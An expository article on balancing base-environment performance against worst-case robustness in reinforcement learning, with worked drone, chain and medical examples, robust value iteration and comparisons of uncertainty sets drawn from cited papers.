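# Balancing performance in a base environment against robustness to rare dangerous conditions in reinforcement learning

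## The problem and the concepts it needs

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program tries actions, receives a number called a reward after each one, and shifts towards behaviour that earns more reward over time. Suppose engineers train a delivery drone's controller this way, rewarding it for parcels that arrive fast and intact. In calm air, the drone earns the most reward by flying fast, low and close to buildings, with its motors near full power. On rare occasions a violent gust comes round a corner, and a drone flying this way has neither the spare thrust nor the room to recover. A slower drone that kept its distance from walls would probably survive, but it would deliver late on every calm day. The engineers have to decide how much calm-air performance to give up for safety in the gust.

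If one flight in ten thousand meets the gust, a crash there lowers average performance by only a ten-thousandth of the crash penalty, so training on the average hardly moves the controller away from the fast style. Training for the gust alone moves it too far from that style. Scheftelowitsch and Hashemi (2017) point out in *Multi-Objective Approaches to Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Parameters* that hedging against an unlikely worst case can worsen performance in other situations, so they treat performance in each situation as a separate objective. We need some notation to state the engineers' trade-off exactly.

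### Decisions, rewards and returns

The usual mathematical model of such a task is the Markov decision process, or MDP. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) defines an MDP by a set of states, a set of actions, rewards, transition probabilities and a probability distribution over starting states. For the drone, a state $s$ records position, speed, tilt and battery charge, and an action $a$ is a setting of the motors. The transition probability $P(s,a,s')$ is the chance that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, and the drone then collects the reward $r(s,a,s')$. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action. That holds for the drone only if the state contains everything that affects these probabilities, including wind, so a drone without a wind sensor observes only part of the state.

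A policy, written $\pi$, is the rule that picks actions. The simplest kind gives each action a probability based only on the current state. More generally, a policy can use the whole history of states and actions so far, which makes a large difference for rare dangers. The drone's current position and speed don't show whether it is windy, but a policy that also uses the last few seconds of flight can detect wind because the drone has been drifting off the course its motors should have produced.

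The return is the total reward of one run, usually with later rewards discounted by a factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. It varies from run to run, so the standard measure of a policy is the expected return,

$$R(\pi,P)=\mathbb{E}\big[\,r_0+\gamma r_1+\gamma^2 r_2+\cdots\ \big|\ \pi,P\,\big],$$

where $r_t$ is the reward that the drone collects at step $t$, and the expectation averages over all the runs that policy $\pi$ could produce under transition probabilities $P$. With $\gamma=0.99$, a reward a hundred steps ahead counts for about 37% of the same reward now. One can also read $1-\gamma$ as the chance, at every step, that the run stops and nothing more comes in. Many experiments instead stop after a fixed number of steps and add the rewards up undiscounted; the definitions below work either way.

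The value function $V^{\pi,P}(s)$ is the policy's expected return when the run begins in state $s$. Its average over the possible starting states is $R(\pi,P)$. The action with the best immediate reward can be a bad choice if it leads to a state of low value. For example, a shortcut through a narrow gap immediately saves the drone a few seconds, but puts it in a state of low value if the air in the gap is rough.

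### Base return, worst-case return and the price of robustness

The base environment is the designated set of typical conditions in which the policy must do well, here flight in calm air. Researchers usually call it the nominal environment or nominal model. Write $P_0$ for its transition probabilities. The base return of a policy is its expected return there,

$$B(\pi)=R(\pi,P_0),$$

and $\pi_0$ will stand for a policy with the highest base return.

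A dangerous condition is a rare change in dynamics, sensing or actuation under which ordinary behaviour can cause severe loss. If the dynamics change and $P_d$ denotes the new transition probabilities, the condition is dangerous when $R(\pi_0,P_d)$ is far below $R(\pi_0,P_0)$. Giving up base performance for robustness can only be worthwhile if some other policy also does much better than $\pi_0$ under $P_d$. For example, if a hurricane would destroy any airborne drone however it flew, flying more slowly on calm days would not help.

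The designers seldom know one exact $P_d$. They therefore work with an uncertainty set $\mathcal{U}$, a collection of environment models against which they require the policy to be robust. It can be a short list (calm air, a gust from the left, a gust from the right) or a range of physical parameters, such as every wind speed up to some limit. In theoretical work it is often a ball around the base environment. Chi, Chen and Wei (2025), in *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, define such a ball by a radius $\sigma$ and a distance between probability distributions. With the distance known as total variation it reads

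$$\mathcal{U}=\Big\{P:\ \tfrac12\sum_{s'}\big|P(s,a,s')-P_0(s,a,s')\big|\le\sigma\ \text{ for every } s \text{ and } a\Big\}.$$

At $\sigma=0$, the uncertainty set contains only the base environment. At $\sigma=0.05$, up to five percentage points of probability can move from some next states to others. This limit applies separately to each state and action, which makes possible the robust Bellman equation, a recursion for worst-case values. A set this small can include a slight chance of a gust at every step, but not a certain gust, because that would change the outcome of nearly every action almost completely. A small radius therefore suits estimation errors better than storms, and designers who care about storms have to add them to the set deliberately.

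The worst-case return of a policy is the lowest expected return it gets from any model in the set:

$$W(\pi)=\inf_{P\in\mathcal{U}}R(\pi,P).$$

As long as $\mathcal{U}$ contains $P_0$, the worst-case return cannot exceed the base return. The worst-case model depends on the policy. For a fast drone it may be the gust, and for a slow one it may be a weak battery, because the drone spends longer in the air. Grand-Clément describes the minimization as the move of an adversary who picks the model that lowers the policy's return. In the basic version, the adversary picks one model before the run begins and keeps it to the end. That fits a drone that takes off with a heavier parcel than usual. To represent a gust in mid-flight, the adversary must be able to switch models from step to step. One must then also specify whether the adversary can observe the current state and action, the state alone,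 or neither before each move.

The price of robustness is the base return that a robust policy gives up compared with the best policy for the base environment alone:

$$C(\pi)=B(\pi_0)-B(\pi).$$

It is never negative. For a control problem where the aim is to keep a cost low, *Optimality of Linear Policies in Distributionally Robust Linear Quadratic Control* (2025) calls the same quantity the nominal gap, the extra cost of using the robust policy under nominal conditions. The paper also defines a worst-case gap, the extra worst-case cost of using the nominally best policy. In terms of returns, the worst-case gap is the highest worst-case return any policy can reach minus $W(\pi_0)$, which is the most that robustness could add to the worst-case return.

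*Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses "statistical price of robustness" to refer to the number of samples a learner needs, not to lost base return. Expressing lost base return as a percentage means little unless one knows where zero lies on the reward scale. Grand-Clément notes that adding a constant to every reward leaves the best policies unchanged. It also leaves the difference $C(\pi)$ unchanged, because every policy's return rises by the same amount, but it changes the percentage. A fall from 100 to 90 is a loss of 10%, while a fall from 200 to 190 is a loss of 5%.

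What remains is to look at both returns at once. Xu and Mannor, in *The Robustness-Performance Tradeoff in Markov Decision Processes*, place each policy in a plane with base performance on one axis and worst-case performance on the other. A policy $\pi'$ dominates $\pi$ if

$$B(\pi')\ge B(\pi)\quad\text{and}\quad W(\pi')\ge W(\pi),$$

with at least one of the two strictly greater. The Pareto frontier consists of the policies that no other policy dominates. From any of them, the engineers can raise one return only by lowering the other. At one end of the frontier the base return is as high as it can be and the price is zero; at the other end the worst-case return is as high as it can be. If a single policy reaches both maxima, the frontier shrinks to one point and the engineers have no dilemma. Policies off the frontier waste something. For that reason a positive price is no proof of a real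 trade-off: a training run that went badly can also yield a policy with a low base return, and with no gain in safety to show for it.

### Three kinds of danger

The gust changes how the drone moves. Other dangers affect the sensors or the motors instead. *Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a collection of test tasks for robust methods, places disturbances at several points in the loop between policy and environment, three of which matter here.

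- **Changed dynamics.** The environment has transition probabilities $P$ in place of $P_0$, and perhaps different rewards too. Wind, friction and mass are typical causes; for a simulated robot, so is a torso longer than the one it had in training.
- **Corrupted observations.** The true state is $s$, but the policy receives $\tilde{s}=D_s(s)$, where $D_s$ stands for whatever the faulty sensor does. The drone is two metres from the wall and its positioning system reports five.
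- **Altered actions.** The policy picks $a$ and the machine carries out $\tilde{a}=D_a(a)$, as when a worn motor delivers less thrust than the controller ordered.

With all of them present, one step of the loop runs

$$s_t\ \to\ \tilde{s}_t=D_s(s_t)\ \to\ a_t\sim\pi(\cdot\mid\tilde{s}_t)\ \to\ \tilde{a}_t=D_a(a_t)\ \to\ s_{t+1}\sim P(\cdot\mid s_t,\tilde{a}_t).$$

The worst-case return has the same meaning, but the uncertainty set now contains combinations of $P$, $D_s$ and $D_a$ from which the adversary may choose. Gu and colleagues also let disturbances differ in timing, from every step to once per episode, and in whether they are random or chosen to do harm.

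These kinds of disturbance partly overlap. Altering an action amounts to changing the dynamics, since executing $D_a(a)$ when the policy chose $a$ is equivalent to giving $a$ different effects. *Learning Robust Policy against Disturbance in Transition Dynamics via State-Conservative Policy Optimization* (2021) mentions the use of action disturbances to represent unmodelled dynamics. Action disturbances cannot represent every change in dynamics, because a gust can push a drone in ways that its own motors cannot reproduce. Corrupted observations are less like a change in dynamics, because the physical state and the laws of motion stay the same and only the policy's information about them is wrong.

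Results for one kind of danger may not carry over to another. In gusts, a drone benefits from correcting hard and fast whenever its sensors show a drift, but if the sensors are faulty, the same habit steers it off course. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), who present a library of robust training methods in *RobustRLlib*, caution that robustness to one shift does not necessarily extend to others or to combinations of them. The shifts they list also include delays in the control loop and changes in the appearance or meaning of a scene. *Characterising the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control using Disturbance Injection* (2022) found that trained agents were more susceptible to disturbed dynamics and observations than to disturbed actions. The base performance a drone loses when it is made robust to weakened motors is thus weak evidence of how much it would lose if it were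 made robust to gusts.

### Safety constraints and risk aversion

Robustness, in the sense used here, is about expected return across several environments. Two neighbouring ideas apply within a single one.

A safety constraint limits an expected cost. Chen and colleagues assign a cost $c_t$ to each step, such as time spent too near a wall, and train the policy to maximize return subject to $\mathbb{E}[\sum_t c_t]\le d$, where $d$ is a budget. A drone can satisfy this constraint in calm air and still hit the wall in a gust, because limiting the expected cost in one environment does not limit it in another.

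Risk aversion is a preference for avoiding bad chance outcomes when the transition probabilities are known and fixed. A designer can express it by scoring a policy on its worst runs, for instance by CVaR (conditional value at risk), the average return over the worst fraction of outcomes. A policy that performs almost equally well on every calm-air flight would satisfy a risk-averse designer, but its worst-case return over a set of environments that includes the gust could be very low.

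### Choosing the base environment

The mathematics does not determine which environment should be called $P_0$; that choice is a value judgement. Xu and Mannor observe that plain worst-case analysis treats the nominal model as just another member of the uncertainty set. Singling it out, and measuring how much performance robustness sacrifices there, assumes that performance under those conditions matters more than performance under the others.

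Choosing the most frequent conditions as the base environment may be reasonable for a parcel service, but others could reasonably choose differently. A rescue drone spends most of its flying hours practicing in good weather, but people need it in storms, so its owners could sensibly make the storm the base environment and treat calm air as secondary. The same slow, sturdy policy would then have little or no price of robustness for them, but a high one for the parcel service. People who live under the flight path might choose differently again, since a crash could harm them and they gain little from fast delivery.

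People can disagree in the same way about the position on the frontier. Xu and Mannor treat the exact trade-off as a subjective choice for the decision maker. They also warn that the appeal of a robust solution depends heavily on the uncertainty set, which is often chosen by an ad hoc criterion. If an engineer widens the set from strong winds to extreme ones, the worst-case return of every policy can fall even though the policies haven't changed.

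## Why one policy often cannot be best in both conditions

Suppose the delivery drone has only two options. At take-off it commits to flying fast or flying slowly, before it can sense whether a gust is on the way, and it keeps to that speed for the whole flight. The returns are:

| | Calm air | Gust |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10 | −500 |
| Slow | 8 | 6 |

The uncertainty set contains just calm air and the gust. A policy may also choose its speed at random. If it flies fast with probability $q$, its base return is

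$$10q+8(1-q)=8+2q,$$

and its return in the gust is

$$-500q+6(1-q)=6-506q.$$

The second number is lower than the first for every $q$, so the worst-case return is always the return in the gust, $6-506q$.

If base return is plotted on the horizontal axis and worst-case return on the vertical axis, the policies form a straight line from the slow policy at (8, 6) to the fast policy at (10, −500). The whole line is the Pareto frontier, because any change in $q$ raises one return and lowers the other. Each extra point of base return lowers worst-case return by 253 points, so mixing is a poor compromise. A drone that flies fast on one flight in a hundred has a base return of 8.02 instead of 8, but its worst-case return drops from 6 to 0.94.

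A designer who looks only at the worst case picks $q=0$, the slow policy. This gives up $10-8=2$ points of base return, or 20% of the best base return if zero is a sensible baseline, such as the value of leaving the drone on the ground. Two points is small next to a loss of 500, but with one gust in ten thousand flights, the fast policy still has the better average, about 9.95 against 8.00.

### Where the conflict comes from

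At take-off, the drone's sensors give the same readings whether or not a gust is coming, but the best action depends on whether one is. If the drone could sense the gust in time, a single policy could fly fast in calm air and slowly in the gust, collecting 10 and 6, and the frontier would shrink to one point.

*Multi-Environment MDPs with Prior and Universal Semantics* (Bordais and Raskin, 2026) studies decision problems of this sort, where the controller observes the state but not which of several environments it is in. In one example, a player must guess which of two card types is more common in a deck. The deck has either two copies of card 1 and one of card 2, or the reverse. A player who must guess immediately can't guarantee better than a 50% chance of winning. If the rules allow unlimited draws before the guess, the player can bring the chance of winning as close to 1 as desired, whichever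 deck is used. The conflict therefore depends on having to act before gathering enough evidence to tell the environments apart.

Sometimes a policy can find out which condition it is in by making a mistake. Grand-Clément gives an example in which the process keeps returning to one state with two actions. In each of the two models in the uncertainty set, one action leads to a reward of 1 and the other to no reward, but the rewarded action differs between the models. The best policy that uses only the current state picks each action half the time and gets half the maximum return in either model. A policy with memory can use the result of its first action to choose correctly from then on, so it risks losing only the first reward. The drone cannot learn this way because its first mistake is a crash.

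Perfect sensors do not always remove the problem. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) describes a robot zookeeper that must find the otters in a zoo it has never visited. It can look through every window, which works 95% of the time in any zoo, or it can read a map. In the training zoos it learns to read every map correctly, so ordinary training favours the map. If it then reads fewer than 95% of new maps correctly, looking through the windows would have been better, despite being five percentage points worse in training. Each new map shows exactly where the otters are, but the robot does not know for certain how to read it, and the paper treats that uncertainty as a hidden part of the state.

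A second source of conflict is physical: high performance often uses up the margin that danger requires. *Time-optimal* flight, meaning flight along the fastest possible path, is a clear case. *Time-Optimal Planning for Quadrotor Waypoint Flight* (2021) explains that such a path keeps the motors almost always at their limits, which leaves no spare thrust for correcting even a small disturbance. The remedy is to plan as if the motors were weaker than they are. The racing drone in that work could produce thrust of about four times its weight, and the planned lap times show what each bit of margin cost:

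| Thrust allowed in the plan (multiple of weight) | Planned lap time |
|---|---|
| 3.6 | 5.81 s |
| 3.3 | 6.10 s |
| 3.15 | 6.27 s |
| 2.5 | 7.14 s |

The researchers flew the 3.3 and 3.15 plans. Going from 3.6 to 3.15 adds 0.46 seconds, about 8%. Every timed lap still beat the best lap of two professional pilots, so a policy can give up noticeable speed for robustness and still perform very well. A planner computed these paths rather than a learned policy, but both face the same thrust limit.

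The margin can also shrink during a flight. *Guidance & Control Networks for Time-Optimal Quadcopter Flight* (2023) notes that the top speed of a drone's rotors varies with the aerodynamic load and can fall as the battery drains. A controller that relies on full rotor speed and precisely timed switches between minimum and maximum then commands thrust that the motors can't deliver. Learned policies run into the same limits. In *MonoRace* (2026), which trained a racing drone by reinforcement learning, an early policy switched almost exclusively between minimum and maximum motor commands and overheated the motors. The team added a penalty to the reward and, for slower and safer policies, capped the progress per step that could earn reward, which in effect limited the drone's speed.

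A given amount of caution reduces performance more in some systems than in others. Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Linear-Quadratic Control*, analyse linear systems, which are simple enough for exact formulas. They note that controllers built to withstand worst-case disturbances often perform much worse under ordinary random ones. In their analysis, the size of this trade-off depends on properties of the system such as its stability and its controllability, which is roughly how readily the control inputs can steer it.

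### How far the base-optimal policy can fall short

The −500 in the drone example was simply an assumption. Panaganti and Kalathil (2022), in *Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model*, asked how badly the best policy for the base environment can do in general, and proved what they call the Robustness Gap theorem. It says that there is a problem with only two models, $P_0$ and $P'$, in which

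$$W(\pi_0)\le \max_\pi W(\pi)-\frac{c}{1-\gamma},$$

where $c$ is a positive constant and both worst-case returns start from one particular state. The factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ measures how far ahead the discounting looks: it is the total value of a reward of 1 at every step for ever. The shortfall can thus grow as fast as the scale of the returns themselves.

The proof uses only two states, 0 and 1, and two actions, left and right. The process starts in state 0. Going left gives a reward of 0 and keeps the process there. Going right gives a reward of $-100\gamma/99$ and leads to state 1, where going right again gives a reward of 1. This second move keeps the process in state 1 under $P_0$ but returns it to state 0 under $P'$.

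Under $P_0$, the policy that always goes right pays the fee once and then collects 1 at every step. Its base return is

$$\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}-\frac{100\gamma}{99},$$

which is positive whenever $\gamma$ is above 0.01. Always going right is therefore the best policy for the base environment. Under $P'$ the same policy goes round in a loop. Each round costs the fee and brings back a reward of 1 one step later, for a net loss of $100\gamma/99-\gamma=\gamma/99$. A round takes two steps, so each loss counts $\gamma^2$ times as much as the one before, and the total is

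$$-\frac{\gamma}{99}\left(1+\gamma^2+\gamma^4+\cdots\right)=-\frac{\gamma}{99(1-\gamma^2)}.$$

The policy that always goes left returns 0 in both models. No policy can beat 0 under $P'$, because the fee is always larger than the discounted reward it brings, so 0 is the best possible worst-case return. The shortfall of the base-optimal policy is therefore $\gamma/(99(1-\gamma^2))$. Since $1-\gamma^2=(1-\gamma)(1+\gamma)$ and $1+\gamma\le 2$, this is at least $\gamma/(198(1-\gamma))$, which proves the theorem with $c=\gamma/198$.

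The result looks less alarming with numbers. The shortfall is only about 0.5 with $\gamma=0.99$ and about 5 with $\gamma=0.999$. It grows in proportion to $1/(1-\gamma)$, staying near half a percent of it. At $\gamma=0.99$, the base-optimal policy earns 98 in the base environment, and always going left gives up all of it to avoid a possible loss of 0.5. Very few engineers would accept that trade. The theorem also covers only policies that depend only on the current state. A policy with memory could go right twice and then stay in state 0 if it returned there. It would still earn 98 under $P_0$ and lose only 0.01 under $P'$.

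Other examples show larger failures. *Online Policy Optimization for Robust MDP* (2022) proves that the base-optimal policy can do worse in the worst case than a policy that picks actions uniformly at random. *Vector Bellman Theory for Multichain Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2026) compares a planner that uses only the base environment with a robust one on three small models, scoring policies by their average reward per step. The base-environment planner's final worst-case scores were −2, −1 and 0.1, while the best possible were 0, −0.075 and 0.4. In two of the three models, it chose the risky controller no matter how many iterations it ran, because it was correctly solving a problem that leaves out the danger.

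The researchers designed these models to contain severe conflicts, so the results show that such conflicts are possible but not how common they are.

### When robustness costs almost nothing

*First-order Policy Optimization for Robust Markov Decision Process* (Li, Lan and Zhao, 2022) gives a contrasting example, restated here in rewards instead of costs. The agent first chooses to go right or left. Going right gives an immediate reward of 1 and nothing afterwards. Going left starts a long chain of $k$ states with no reward until the last move, which gives a reward worth $1+\varepsilon$ after discounting. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, going left is the best policy in the base environment, but only by 1.01 to 1.

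In the perturbed model, each of $k-1$ moves along the chain succeeds with probability $p=0.99$ and otherwise leads to a dead end with no reward. Going left is now worth

$$(1+\varepsilon)\,p^{\,k-1}.$$

For $k=101$ that is about 0.37, and for $k=501$ it is less than 0.01. Going right is still worth 1, so the policy that was within $\varepsilon$ of optimal in the base environment is now optimal. A designer who chose it would have given up only 0.01 of base return, or 1%, to avoid losing most of the return.

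No transition probability in this example changes by more than one percentage point, so an uncertainty set of radius 0.01 is enough to include the perturbed model. The small changes do damage because they are repeated along the chain, and a failure at any step loses the whole payoff, which comes only at the end. Li and colleagues identify this sparse reward as the key ingredient and believe the same mechanism may be an important cause of brittle behaviour in practice.

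Robustness is cheap here because the base environment has a second policy that is almost as good as the first and does not depend on the chain. Kumar, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *One Solution is Not All You Need*, turn this idea into a definition. Let $\pi_d$ be the best policy for a changed environment $P_d$. They look at the environments for which

$$R(\pi_0,P_0)-R(\pi_d,P_0)\le\varepsilon,$$

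and for which $\pi_d$ also produces the same distribution of paths before and after the change. The left side of the inequality is the price of using $\pi_d$ all the time. For the drone in the gust it is 2, and in the example with the chain it is 0.01. Their illustration is a walk through a forest: if something blocks the shortest path, and another path is only slightly longer, then always taking the longer one costs little.

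The condition covers one danger at a time. Suppose the forest has two short paths and a storm may block either one, but not both. Preparing for either blockage alone sacrifices little ordinary performance, but a policy that commits to one path will fail when that path is blocked. Kumar and colleagues therefore train a collection of different near-optimal policies, try each in the changed environment and keep the one that does best. *Discovering Policies with DOMiNO* (2022) follows a similar approach with ten policies on simulated tasks. Its collection matched an ordinary, almost optimal policy under small perturbations and coped better with a variety of changes. This is encouraging evidence that such tasks have distinct near-optimal policies. However, the test allowed ten trial runs with each policy after the change, which a drone could not complete if it crashed on the first.

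Policies that perform identically in the base environment can perform differently in dangerous conditions. Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025), in *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, trained 100 neural networks to imitate an expert controlling a simulated taxi that must finish five jobs before its fuel runs out. Of these, 82 behaved identically and always succeeded. The researchers then tested five of the 82 on a version that required seven jobs. One still always succeeded, another succeeded 94% of the time, a third 18%, and two never did. Choosing the best of the five would not have lowered base return, but no test on the original task could have identified it. *Bounded Robustness in Reinforcement Learning via Lexicographic Objectives* (2022) states that robustness does not usually arise by itself when a policy is trained in a single, unchanging environment.

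Policies can also tie in the worst case, and a designer who ignores these ties can give up base performance without gaining robustness. *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Abate, Badings and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two actions, where the first reaches a rewarding state with probability $\xi$ and the second with probability $2\xi$. The uncertainty set includes every $\xi$ from 0 to 0.5. At $\xi=0$ both actions earn nothing, so every policy has the same worst-case return, and a method that maximizes only worst-case return may choose either action. If the base environment has $\xi=0.25$, then with the paper's discount factor of 0.9 the second action gives a return of 4.5 and the first about 2.9. Choosing the first would lose 1.6 points of base return without improving the worst case. The paper's method avoids this by choosing, among the policies that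 tie in the worst case, one for which no other policy does at least as well across the whole uncertainty set and better somewhere in it.

The price of robustness therefore depends heavily on how many near-optimal policies the base environment has. For any price $\varepsilon$ that the engineers are willing to pay, the best worst-case return they can get is

$$w(\varepsilon)=\max\{\,W(\pi): B(\pi)\ge B(\pi_0)-\varepsilon\,\}.$$

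In the chain example, $w$ reaches its maximum when the policy gives up 0.01 of base return. For the drone, $w$ equals $-500+253\varepsilon$ and reaches its maximum of 6 only when the drone gives up 2 points in calm air, because its only options are flying fast, flying slow, and mixtures of the two. A third option, such as flying fast but further from the walls, might earn 9.8 in calm air and 5 in the gust. The drone could then be nearly as safe as possible while giving up only 0.2 points instead of 2. Having more near-optimal policies helps only if some of them are safer in the dangerous condition. A thousand routes that all pass close to the same wall at full speed would not reduce the loss in calm air needed for safety.

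## Training for the worst case and what it gives up

The most direct way to make a policy robust is to train it for the worst model in the uncertainty set. The designer looks for a policy that solves

$$\max_\pi\ \min_{P\in\mathcal{U}}R(\pi,P).$$

This is the max-min objective. For each policy, the minimum finds the model that gives the lowest return, and the maximum selects the policy whose lowest return is highest. The objective therefore maximizes $W(\pi)$ and does not include $B(\pi)$. As Xu and Mannor complained, it treats the base environment like any other member of the set, so the designer cannot directly control how much base return the policy gives up.

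### One step of robust value iteration

An uncertainty set usually contains infinitely many models, so nobody can try them one by one. The robust Bellman equation gets around this by treating each decision separately. Shi, Li and colleagues (2023), in *The Curious Price of Distributional Robustness in Reinforcement Learning*, write it for rewards that depend only on the state and action:

$$Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\min_{p\in\mathcal{U}_{s,a}}\sum_{s'}p(s')V(s'),\qquad V(s)=\max_a Q(s,a).$$

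Here $\mathcal{U}_{s,a}$ contains the next-state distributions that the adversary may choose after action $a$ in state $s$. $Q(s,a)$ is the worst-case return from taking that action and then acting as well as possible, and $V(s)$ is the worst-case value of the state. If $\mathcal{U}_{s,a}$ contains only the base distribution, the equation becomes the ordinary Bellman equation.

Robust value iteration starts with a guess for $V$, usually zero everywhere, and repeatedly applies the equation to every state. Suppose one of these sweeps reaches a state where the drone is approaching a corner. The drone can cut the corner or go wide for the same immediate reward, so only the next state matters. The current values are 100 for getting round early, 90 for getting round late and 0 for a crash. In the base environment, cutting the corner gets the drone round early with probability 0.98 and crashes it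 with probability 0.02. Going wide always gets it round late. The expected value is 98 for cutting the corner and 90 for going wide, so ordinary value iteration would favor cutting the corner.

In the robust version the adversary moves first. Suppose that it may choose any distribution $p$ whose chi-square divergence from the base distribution $p_0$ is at most $\delta$:

$$\sum_{s'}\frac{(p(s')-p_0(s'))^2}{p_0(s')}\le\delta.$$

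With $\delta=1$, the adversary can raise the probability of a crash from 0.02 to 0.16, which lowers the value of cutting the corner to 84. It cannot lower the value of going wide, which stays at 90, because a chi-square set only changes the probabilities of outcomes that are already possible in the base environment. The policy therefore chooses to go wide. The new value of the state is the immediate reward plus $90\gamma$, and the algorithm moves on to the next state.

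Each sweep multiplies the largest error in the values by at most $\gamma$. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and $\gamma=0.99$, fewer than 700 sweeps bring every value to within 0.1 of the right answer, on a scale from 0 to 100. The adversary's move also takes little computation, because Shi and colleagues reduce it to a search over a single number. At the corner, the chi-square adversary subtracts $\sqrt{\delta}$ times the standard deviation of the next state's value. That standard deviation is 14 for cutting the corner and 0 for going wide.

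The shape of the uncertainty set matters as much as its size. With the total-variation ball defined earlier, the adversary can move probability $\sigma$ from good outcomes to a crash, even after an action that never causes a crash in the base environment. At $\sigma=0.14$, cutting the corner is again worth 84, but going wide is now worth only $0.86\times 90=77.4$. The robust policy therefore cuts the corner, and would do so until $\sigma$ exceeded 0.8. Going wide lowers the base return and gives almost no protection, because the adversary can crash the drone on either route. Worst-case training produces a careful policy only if the set reflects that some actions are safer than others.

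### Why rectangular sets are tractable and too pessimistic

The robust Bellman equation relies on an assumption called rectangularity: the adversary's choice for one state and action doesn't restrict its choices for any other. In symbols, the uncertainty set is a product,

$$\mathcal{U}=\prod_{s,a}\mathcal{U}_{s,a}.$$

A looser version, s-rectangularity, lets the adversary's choices for different actions in the same state depend on each other, but its choices in different states must still be independent. In both versions, one large minimization over whole models splits into many small ones. Goyal and Grand-Clement (2018), in *Robust Markov Decision Process*, point out that without any such structure, even computing the worst-case return of one fixed policy is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can do it efficiently in general.

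The drawback of a rectangular set is that it allows the worst case to occur in every state at once. Suppose a delivery route has ten corners, five exposed to east wind and five to west wind, and the drone gets past a corner with probability 0.9 when the wind blows on it and always gets past otherwise. If the wind keeps one direction for the whole flight, the drone completes the route with probability $0.9^5$, or about 59%. A rectangular set that allows either wind at each corner also includes the case where the wind blows on the drone at all ten, which lowers the probability to $0.9^{10}$, or about 35%. This set is the right one if gusts really do change direction from corner to corner, but if steady winds are the only real danger, a policy trained on it gives up base return to prepare for weather that cannot happen.

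Goyal and Grand-Clement propose a set in which many states share the same uncertainty. They write each next-state distribution as a mixture of a small number $k$ of *factors*:

$$P(s,a,s')=\sum_{i=1}^{k}u_i(s,a)\,w_i(s').$$

Each factor $w_i$ is a probability distribution over next states. The weights $u_i(s,a)$ are fixed, and the adversary picks each factor independently from its own set. Changing one factor changes the outcome of every state and action that uses it, much as a change of wind affects every exposed corner. Because the factors are picked independently, a form of robust value iteration still works. In each sweep, the adversary picks the worst version of every factor, and then the policy picks the best action in every state.

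### What the robust policies gave up

Goyal and Grand-Clement tested both kinds of set on two small problems. In one, an operator decides when to repair a machine that wears out. In the other, a doctor chooses a low, medium or high drug dose for a patient whose health moves between five states until death. Higher doses earn less reward because the treatment is more invasive. A number $\tau$ limits how far the adversary can move any single probability, either in the transitions or in the factors. The rectangular set is s-rectangular. Returns are scaled so that the base-optimal policy earns 100 in the base environment.

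| Problem | $\tau$ | Base return of factor-robust policy | Worst case over factor set: base-optimal → factor-robust | Base return of rectangular-robust policy | Worst case over rectangular set: base-optimal → rectangular-robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | 0.05 | 100.00 | 94.40 → 94.40 | 99.28 | 91.74 → 91.90 |
| Machine | 0.07 | 100.00 | 92.21 → 92.21 | 98.53 | 88.56 → 89.09 |
| Machine | 0.09 | 100.00 | 90.04 → 90.04 | 97.81 | 85.46 → 86.62 |
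| Patient | 0.05 | 100.00 | 50.26 → 50.26 | 91.48 | 45.75 → 52.09 |
| Patient | 0.07 | 92.92 | 41.74 → 42.29 | 91.35 | 37.37 → 44.39 |
| Patient | 0.09 | 92.92 | 35.63 → 36.56 | 89.56 | 31.51 → 38.69 |

The two worst-case columns refer to different sets, so 36.56 and 38.69 should each be compared with the base-optimal policy's value on the same set, not with each other.

For the machine, the factor-robust policy was identical to the base-optimal one, so it gave up no base return. The rectangular-robust policy at $\tau=0.09$ gave up 2.19 points of base return and gained 1.16 in the worst case. Goyal and Grand-Clement also tried the policies on 10,000 random models in which any probability could differ from its base value by up to $\tau$. At $\tau=0.09$, the base-optimal policy averaged 97.6 and the rectangular-robust policy 95.8, so the rectangular-robust policy did better only when an adversary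 chose the model.

The potential loss is much larger in the patient problem, where the base-optimal policy can lose about two thirds of its return. At $\tau=0.09$, the rectangular-robust policy gave up 10.44 points of base return to gain 7.18 points in the worst case, a trade many doctors might accept. The factor-robust policy gave up 7.08 points to gain only 0.93. Goyal and Grand-Clement describe the factor set as less conservative, and its policies had higher base returns in every row. They also did better on the random models, averaging 73.8 against 64.9 at $\tau=0.09$. But at that $\tau$, the factor-robust policy gave up about 7.6 points of base return for each point gained in the worst case, compared with about 1.5 for the rectangular-robust policy.

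Under the max-min objective, any gain in worst-case return, however small, outweighs any loss of base return. A more realistic uncertainty set removes some needless caution, but the objective still doesn't weigh the loss of base return against the gain in worst-case return.

### Deciding when to move patients to intensive care

Grand-Clément, Goyal and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Policies for Proactive ICU Transfers*, applied the factor approach to deciding when to move hospital patients to the intensive care unit (ICU). Patients who suddenly deteriorate on a general ward and need an unplanned move to the ICU tend to do worse than those admitted there directly. Moving patients early may help them, but it also fills beds that sicker patients may need. The researchers estimated their model from almost 300,000 hospitalizations at 21 Kaiser Permanente hospitals in Northern California. The state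 is a score for how ill the patient is, and the policy either transfers the patient now or waits.

Under conditions that the researchers expect to hold in practice, the best policy for the estimated model transfers every patient whose score is above some threshold. The best robust policy has the same form, and they prove that its threshold is never higher, so it transfers at least as many patients.

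This happens because the model gives a fixed reward for transferring a patient, while the value of waiting depends on how the illness develops, which is uncertain. The adversary can lower the value of waiting but not the reward for a transfer. So if transferring is the better choice in the estimated model, it is also the better choice in the worst case. The result could change if the uncertainty set also covered how patients fare in a crowded ICU. The adversary could then lower the value of a transfer too, and the robust policy might wait longer.

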